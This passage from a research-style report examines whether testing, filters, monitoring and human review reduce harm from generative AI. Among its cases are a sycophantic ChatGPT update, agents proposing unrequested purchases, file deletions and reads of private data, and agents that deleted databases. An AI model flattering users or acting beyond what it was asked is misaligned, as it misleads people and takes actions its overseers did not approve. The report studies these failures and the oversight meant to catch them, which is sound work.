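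OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so one correct warning does not show how reliable their unease is. A company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. But a specific complaint that the model flatters people deserves more weight than a general feeling that it is off, particularly when the trial measured whether users liked the model.

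OpenAI changed its rules in response to both failures:

- Problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' judgement and the user trial looked good.
- Sycophancy tests became part of the review, and the company promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.
- Some updates would first go to users who volunteered to try them and give feedback.
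- OpenAI would announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations.

The effect of these rules is hard to judge. GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating, and experts interviewed for the investigation considered it safer. But OpenAI had also changed the model, so the improvement may not have come from the review. Commercial pressure also continued. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

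Withdrawing the update did not end the problem either. OpenAI restored a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

A review can also miss harm because it tests the model rather than the circumstances in which people use it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examines 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have, and assigns each incident one main cause.

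| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How an organisation designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The largest group includes 398 cases where the product was unsuitable for its setting, 227 where an organisation broke rules, and 146 involving overreliance or a misleadingly human design. Snap's My AI chatbot, for example, discussed age-inappropriate subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Hallucination was the main cause of only 47 incidents.

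Jiao and colleagues argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. Tests usually grade one reply at a time, so they can miss a child's growing dependence on an AI companion over several weeks in which no single reply breaks a rule. The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not look up the products' scores, so their data can't show that the products had passed their tests.

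The small share of incidents caused by model failures could be evidence that testing works. If developers find and fix most of a model's faults before release, the incidents that remain will mostly have other causes. But the share would also be small if model failures were less likely to make the news.

The counts are also uncertain. Most of the incidents came from the OECD's news-based monitor, and many involved other kinds of AI, such as TikTok's recommendations and a school's weapons detector. The coders' agreement on causes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, which supports only tentative conclusions. They disagreed most when choosing between causes in the same group, such as unsuitable settings and broken rules, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the counts for individual causes.

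The study gives companies more reason to broaden testing than to reduce it. A reviewer using an account registered to a 13-year-old could have found the problem with My AI before launch. A child's dependence on an AI companion would be much harder to find, because a short trial would end before it developed.

### Tested and untested products

Nobody appears to have compared incidents involving generative AI products that were reviewed with incidents involving similar products that weren't. The closest evidence concerns AI medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration keeps records of their approvals and recalls.

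*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%), compared with 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). Information on whether there was a study was missing for the remaining 180.

Much of this threefold difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated that the chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, largely overlap.

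*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger association. Among 950 devices, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for those without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests many of the faults were there from the start. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other.

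Both results could mean that testing prevents faults, but manufacturers that test their devices may also be more careful in other ways. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a well-monitored device can have more recalls than a worse one that nobody checks. Chatbots also differ from medical devices in that a developer can change them after release without customers noticing.

### Finding the incidents that review prevented

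If testers find a dangerous fault and the company fixes it before launch, users have nothing to complain about and journalists have nothing to report. The public record therefore makes review look less effective than it is. Faults found before release only occasionally become public, as in Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

Companies could show what review achieves by recording every version they tested, including those they rejected. The records would need to list the faults testers found, how serious they were, what the company changed and who approved the release. An outside auditor could examine them, so companies would not have to publish instructions for attacking their products.

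Williams and colleagues' replay method could help estimate how many failures a review prevented. Suppose a rejected version gives dangerous replies in 20 of every 100,000 replayed conversations, and the released version does so in 5. At ten million conversations a day, the review prevented about 1,500 dangerous replies a day. Only some of those would have led to an incident, and the estimate would miss any fault that the replays couldn't reproduce.

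Comparing the records of two red teams that worked separately could also indicate how many faults both missed. If each team finds 20 faults and 10 of them are the same, each has found half of the other's faults. This suggests that each team finds about half of all faults, so there are about 40 in total. Together the teams have found 30, which leaves about 10 that both missed. The real total would probably be higher, because faults that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other too.

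The most useful record might be of warnings that managers overruled and what happened after those releases. It would show how often testers' doubts are justified, and so how much weight a company should give them when other results look good.

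## Do filters and monitoring reduce harm after release?

Filters and monitoring can reduce harm after release, but only if the company acts on what they detect. The best published evidence of improvement is OpenAI's estimate that a 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies to users in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI measured this itself, and it didn't measure whether fewer users were injured. Filters that look for rare harms also raise far more false alarms than correct ones, so a company can't simply block or report everyone they flag.

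### From a warning to a correction

Monitoring requires a company to do five things: detect a possible problem, judge whether it is real, escalate it to someone who can act, correct it, and check that the correction worked. At the electricity supplier, software might flag a customer's angry message about an exit fee. An employee would compare the chatbot's answer with the current tariff sheet and report the error to the person who manages the documents. That person would delete the old sheet, and someone should then ask the chatbot the same question again.

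A failure at any step wastes the work done before it. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the company fully deals with only 59% of its problems (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If managers act on only one warning in ten, the company fully deals with at most 10% of its problems, however good its filter is.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company applies these steps to users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, and trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to other people. Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts.

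### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police, as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the user's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the user but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a referral.

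Some of its staff apparently disagreed. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police about the user, who had described gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested that allegation.

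The ban failed too, because the shooter opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after the authorities had published her name. Detection had worked in June, but OpenAI neither shared the warning outside the company nor kept her off the product. A ban can even make monitoring harder, because a user who returns under another name appears to have no history.

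Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find grounds to act, and then keep the shooter from getting or using a gun for eight months. The province argues in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI wants the families' separate lawsuits moved from California to British Columbia, partly because they involve the province's police, mental health services and gun regulation.

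Outsiders also can't easily judge the decision, because OpenAI has not released the conversations. According to Weichel, it refused the province's request for them. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that in October the company challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case.

OpenAI's later statements show that its threshold mattered, because the company would have referred the account under its new criteria. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made the criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon and a time. He dated some of this work to "several months ago", and Global News reported that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, the company could have re-examined its earlier bans in time.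 Canada's AI minister asked for a similar review in March, when he told OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

With a lower threshold, the police would also receive private conversations from people who would never have hurt anyone. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that companies should disclose more about how they decide whom to report, rather than simply report more users. Outsiders currently can't tell how cautious OpenAI is. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026 but gives no figure for threats of violence. The Wall Street Journal put the usual number of police referrals at 15 to 30 a year, according to a brief summary by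 the news app Inshorts, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*.

Even with an exact count, judging the threshold would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without a referral and what those users did next. A single case shows that the old rule could miss a killer, but not how many harmless people a stricter rule would have reported to the police.

### Half a million false alarms

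When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose that 10,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 harmful conversations and about 500,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
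|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 499,950 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 99,490,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |

The filter raises about 509,000 flags, of which 9,500, or just under 2%, are correct. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so even a tiny error rate among the harmless conversations produces many false flags.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point by comparing the company's detection system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. That rate matches OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a filter as accurate as the one above would be right about 9% of the time when it flagged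 a message.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what the company does with flagged conversations. If the filter blocks them all, it stops 9,500 harmful conversations and interrupts half a million harmless ones. Only one harmless conversation in 200 is affected, but these will tend to be the ones that resemble harmful conversations, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene. Showing these people a helpline number does little damage. Suspending their accounts does more, and sending the police to their homes could be dangerous. A company can therefore set a low threshold for showing the helpline number and a much higher one for calling the police.

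Human follow-up has a different problem, the workload. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 42,000 hours. If the 100 million conversations were one day's traffic, the company would need some 5,300 people working eight-hour shifts, and 98% of what they read would be harmless. Reviewers who rarely see a real case may also start to expect the next flag to be harmless.

Adding a slower second model, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, can reduce this workload. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, about 18,500 flags remain, of which 46% are correct, and fewer than 200 reviewers could read them all. But the second model also discards correct flags on 950 harmful conversations, so the system misses 1,450 instead of 500.

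This calculation is probably optimistic because it assumes that the second model can easily recognize false alarms. The first filter has already wrongly flagged these conversations, and the second model may make the same mistake with some of them, such as a novelist's murder scene.

Requiring stronger evidence before the first filter flags a conversation would also reduce false alarms but miss more harm. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless conversations but caught 70% of harmful ones, about 12% of its flags would be correct and it would miss 3,000 harmful conversations.

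The company may not know how many cases it misses. In the original example, the 500 missed conversations are among more than 99 million that the filter passed, or about one in 199,000. If staff read 100,000 of these at random, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one harmful one. Companies therefore tend to estimate a filter's catch rate from test conversations they already know are harmful, and the estimate is less reliable the more those tests differ from real use.

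Reviewers deciding whether to refer someone to the police also have to predict what that person will do, which is harder than recognising violent language. Of the 9,500 conversations that the filter correctly flags as violent, perhaps only a handful come from someone who would attack anybody. A better filter would save the reviewers time but would not make that prediction much easier.

### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

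In October 2025 OpenAI reported how an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had changed its replies to users in distress. This is one of the few published cases in which a company studied real conversations, then changed its product and measured the result. OpenAI retrained the model with help from more than 170 clinicians, expanded access to crisis helplines, and sent sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones.

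It then measured the change in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

| Measurement | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations: fall in replies that didn't fully meet OpenAI's standard | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Difficult conversations rated by clinicians: fall in undesired replies | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Difficult conversations graded by software: replies that met the standard, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

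The top row is the most relevant to harm in use because it concerns ChatGPT's actual traffic. OpenAI made the estimate using a standard it wrote itself, and did not publish the rates behind the percentages. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but the first prevents ten times as many bad replies. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

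The clinicians' ratings depend less on OpenAI's software, though the clinicians worked with the company. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the baseline model for real traffic. This may be why the percentages differ. The clinicians agreed with one another about what a good reply was only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI does not report whether they knew which model had written each reply.

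The software's scores are the poorest guide to ordinary use, although they look the most dramatic. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it built these newer tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

Choosing cases in this way also tends to exaggerate the improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in a random 10% of conversations. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, even though it is no better.

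OpenAI's results are consistent with some exaggeration of this kind. In the software-graded test on psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with 65% in real conversations. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 94% in the test and about 80% in real conversations. For suicide and self-harm, it was 61% in the test and 65% in real conversations. The difficult tests correctly showed that the model had improved, but using them to estimate the improvement in ordinary use would have given too high a figure for two of the three subjects.

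All three measurements point in the same direction, so the replies probably did improve. How much users benefited is much less certain. A reply can fall short of OpenAI's standard without hurting anybody, for example by leaving out a helpline number, and even a perfect reply may not help. OpenAI also compared different periods, so changes in who used ChatGPT, or in what they asked, could account for part of the fall in substandard replies in real traffic.

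### The 2026 update

In May 2026 OpenAI published results for another change, which addresses dangers that become clear only over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. Unlike ChatGPT's ordinary memory, they cover only serious safety concerns and last for a limited time. If someone mentions wanting to die and later asks about the strength of a medicine, the note can prompt a more careful answer.

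| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These figures all come from OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases, not from ordinary traffic, so they can't be combined with the 65% reduction from October to calculate a total improvement.

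OpenAI again gives percentages without the scores behind them, but because a score can't exceed 100%, the size of the improvement limits how high the earlier model's score can have been. If the 50% improvement is relative, the model gave the intended reply in at most two thirds of the long suicide and self-harm conversations before the update. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the limit is half. The company had reported in October that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The new tests were presumably harder or covered different risks, so the scores depend heavily on which conversations are chosen.

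OpenAI also checked for side effects. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, and the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Some may still contain mistakes, and a false note that a user had threatened someone could make ChatGPT treat that user with suspicion in later chats.

### Measuring a correction in ordinary use

Outsiders can check whether a correction worked only when the product's output is public. Journalists, for example, found that X's Grok account had begun to refuse most requests for bikini images, while private use continued. For most products, the deployer has to measure the effect.

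Measuring the effect of a correction is fairly easy when the fault is common. Suppose the electricity supplier has staff grade 2,000 randomly chosen conversations from before the correction and 2,000 from after it, without telling them which are which. They find 40 wrong answers from before and 12 from after, so the error rate has fallen from 2% to 0.6%. Allowing for chance, the true fall is probably between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Releasing the correction to a random half of customers first, as in the trial proposed earlier for crisis safeguards, would also rule out the possibility that the rate fell because customers stopped asking about exit fees.

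The same method fails for rare harms because, as with tests before release, a sample of 2,000 conversations will probably contain no example of a reply that occurs once in 10,000. The deployer has to use a filter to find enough cases, so the filter's mistakes affect the results. A new model might express the same dangerous idea in words the filter misses, and the measured rate would fall even though the danger had not.

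### How organisations respond to incidents

Publicly reported responses to AI incidents involve legal action more often than product restrictions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, each represented by one news article. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted any response the article described. The model found no response in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident. A technical fault removed nine more, leaving 6,893 for the model to classify.

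The shares vary between the three databases, and one entry can have up to five labels.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or police action | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the product | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Payment or limits on sales | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Training or support for people affected | 10.8% to 16.5% |
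| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3% to 4.4% |

The entries cover all kinds of AI, not just generative products. Legal action includes arrests and newly filed lawsuits, so it often means that someone outside the company acted against it or against a criminal, not that the company corrected anything.

News coverage also affects the ranking, because lawsuits are public and many repairs are not. Restrictions and other technical corrections are therefore probably more common than the table shows. Denial is probably more common too, because a company that doesn't answer complaints gives journalists little to report.

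The study records what people reportedly did, but not whether it worked. It counts promises as well as completed actions and does not follow up on either, so a promise that was later abandoned could look like a successful correction. The technology news site CNET, for instance, told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but a month later it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

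Some labels are also wrong. One entry concerns ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. It is labeled as a case in which a product was restricted, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. A stronger model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles and found 87% faithful. Most of the others had dropped a qualification, such as who had made a claim, which can make an allegation or a plan read as fact.

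The study's fullest example of a correction is Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023. After a breach exposed users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, corrected several of the violations and reopened it that spring, while the authority continued to investigate. In this case, an outside regulator had the power to keep the product unavailable until the company had made at least some of the corrections.

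## Does a human check catch the errors?

People catch most errors in AI output when they know the subject, have enough time and can see the mistake on the page. They catch far fewer when a wrong answer looks right, when checking it means redoing the work, or when the product has rarely failed. Companies also call some arrangements "human oversight" even though the person has little chance of stopping anything.

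### Correcting, approving and supervising

Suppose the electricity supplier employs people to check its AI's work. Some correct drafts, comparing each letter the model has written with the tariff sheet before it goes out. Others can only approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, such as cancelling a contract, often based on a one-line description. If they wrongly approve one, the damage can be immediate, as with the databases that agents deleted.

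A supervisor watches many cases at once. Having 50 ten-minute chats open leaves 12 seconds for each, so software has to choose which ones the supervisor reads. Most experiments are about correcting drafts, and a few are about approving actions. The closest evidence on supervision comes from older systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and monitoring jobs overlooked problems that the automation had not flagged.

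### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't point out.

The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7%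 to 19.8%. The suggestions were categories, not generated text.

Fluent text may make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that a fluent explanation makes advice seem more credible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. The evidence on time pressure is also indirect. People skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about, as reviewers with long queues usually do.

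It makes sense to trust an AI tool more when it fails less, but a reviewer who does so will probably check its work less carefully. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

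Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what this means for someone who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. Suppose that an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to sort out if nobody catches it. Checking is then worthwhile only if the share of wrong drafts is above:

5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

Above that level, the best policy is to check a better model's drafts more quickly, so 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. If the model's error rate fell from 10% to 2%, the employee would save time, but customers would receive just as many wrong letters. An employee who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is would let through up to ten times as many errors.

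Lijo tested the effect of such overconfidence on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Experts may therefore resist bad advice better than the most alarming figures suggest, though the radiologists' results show that expertise doesn't fully protect them.

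### Doctors with wrong advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one of two recent randomised trials of doctors who had been through AI training, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan the option of consulting a language model's recommendations. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% among doctors offered error-free recommendations and 73.3% among those offered some that contained errors. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it, but the training clearly did not fully protect them from the model's errors.

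*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a possible remedy with 72 doctors, who assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The ratings came from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

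The trial doesn't show which part of the warning helped. The traffic light may have helped because it showed doctors where to look, whereas a general notice that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every answer. In a May 2025 survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents already said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They disliked general warnings and preferred guidance to check the results. However, a green light on a wrong answer could make a doctor less careful.

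### Approving an agent's actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant. Over a pretend day of emails and travel, the assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

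| Unrequested action | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 |

The phone call was harmless, and some people may have welcomed it. Excluding it, participants still approved about a third of the unrequested actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. People might take more care with their own bank accounts, or less care by the hundredth request.

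Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed an action, forbade it or made the assistant ask. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a full randomised experiment. All the groups reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that companies shouldn't rely on that feeling to judge whether an approval system works.

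Real users often stop reading the approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a command to run a script can look routine without showing what the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely, but leaves testing whether this improves decisions to future studies.

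### When checking works well

Checking works much better when the reviewer's task is to look for mistakes and most are visible in the text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports with planted errors, such as omissions, misspellings and confusion between left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. GPT-4 caught 82.7% and was much faster.

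A human check can also greatly improve a draft. *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking software, cites research in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are often odd words, so they may be easier to notice than plausible but false statements from a generative model.

Errors in AI medical notes are also common enough to keep doctors alert. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who used AI note-taking tools, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of them. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. If the tools improve until only one note in 200 is wrong, doctors will have less reason to read each note closely.

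In law, software can help a reviewer find invented citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its flags were correct, so a person would still have to check each one.

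### Making reviewers think first

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that having people write down their own answer before they see the machine's reduces automation bias. But this step takes up much of the time that AI was supposed to save, so it suits a difficult diagnosis better than a routine letter.

A shorter prompt can also help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI tool produced a plan and then a draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance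 the most without making the task feel more demanding, though participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

Explanations have more mixed effects. Doctors who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning about radiology cases were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on the experiment. A plain answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers.

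Explanations can help people use good advice, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. They seem to reduce overreliance mainly when they make an answer easy to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for example, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

### What one check leaves behind, and what a second adds

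Suppose 2% of the electricity supplier's draft letters are wrong. In 10,000 letters, that makes 200 wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Wrong letters left | Share of all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 | 2% |
| Hurried | 40% | 120 | 1.2% |
| Careful | 80% | 40 | 0.4% |

The hurried reviewer leaves three times as many wrong letters as the careful one. If, as Lijo assumes, an error takes five minutes on average to find, catching 40% of errors takes about two and a half minutes per letter, and catching 80% takes about eight. Over 10,000 letters, the careful reviewer spends roughly 900 more hours and catches 80 more errors, or about 11 hours per extra error. That is too long to spend on a misspelt name but could be worth spending on a wrong disconnection notice.

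The table also leaves out any errors that reviewers introduce into correct letters. If the careful reviewer introduced a mistake into 0.5% of the correct letters, that would add 49 wrong letters, more than the 40 already left over.

A second reviewer who also catches 80% of the errors would reduce the 40 wrong letters to eight (0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08%) only if that reviewer is just as likely to catch the errors that the first one missed. For example, 160 of the 200 wrong letters might contain an incorrect figure and 40 might leave out the customer's right to cancel. If both reviewers catch every incorrect figure and overlook every omission, each catches 80%, but the same 40 wrong letters remain after the second review.

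Combining different AI reviewers can catch more errors, but the reviewers can also miss the same ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71. Running the same model again found no further errors, while combining all the systems raised the total to 93. If the 11 systems in his results had missed errors independently, they would all have missed the same one only about once in 6,500 errors. Instead, they all missed seven of the 100, and all seven were errors of omission.

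*For the record* notes that human reviewers also find omissions hard to catch, because they have to recognise that something is absent. Giving the second reviewer a list of what every letter must contain would therefore help the supplier more than asking for another general read.

### Checkers in name only

These calculations apply only if the reviewer can act on what they find. A nominal checker is officially responsible for the output but lacks the time to read it, the information to judge it or the authority to stop it. The supervisor with 12 seconds per chat is one example. If a customer is harmed, the company can blame the supervisor for not stepping in. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

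Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the company made the decision and released it anyway. It would make little sense to blame the testers for what followed. Lawyers who file invented citations, by contrast, could have looked up the cases and refused to sign. Deloitte could also have checked the references in its report before delivering it.

Naming a responsible person may make reviews more careful, because someone who will have to answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and the weaker effects among experts doing their own work are consistent with that. Naming someone also gives colleagues and customers a person to tell about a problem. But accountability doesn't give reviewers more time or power. A reviewer with 12 seconds can't do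 a careful check that might need eight minutes, and one who fears blame but can't investigate may refuse everything.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes choosing reviewers who have the relevant expertise and don't benefit from approving the output, moving them between tasks to prevent fatigue, and monitoring for careless approvals. A company could monitor for these by adding a few letters with known errors to the queue. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who approves 5,000 in a row has probably let through about 100 errors, and the company would find the problem through the planted letters before a customer noticed it.

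## Do firms and countries with more oversight have fewer incidents?

Nobody has shown that firms or countries with more oversight have fewer generative AI incidents. Some studies link better oversight or management to fewer reported risks, better compliance with monitoring rules or stronger share prices, but none of them measured harm. Laws that require companies to report incidents could eventually provide better evidence, but most are too new to have done so, and the reports are generally confidential.

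### EY's figure of 30% fewer risks

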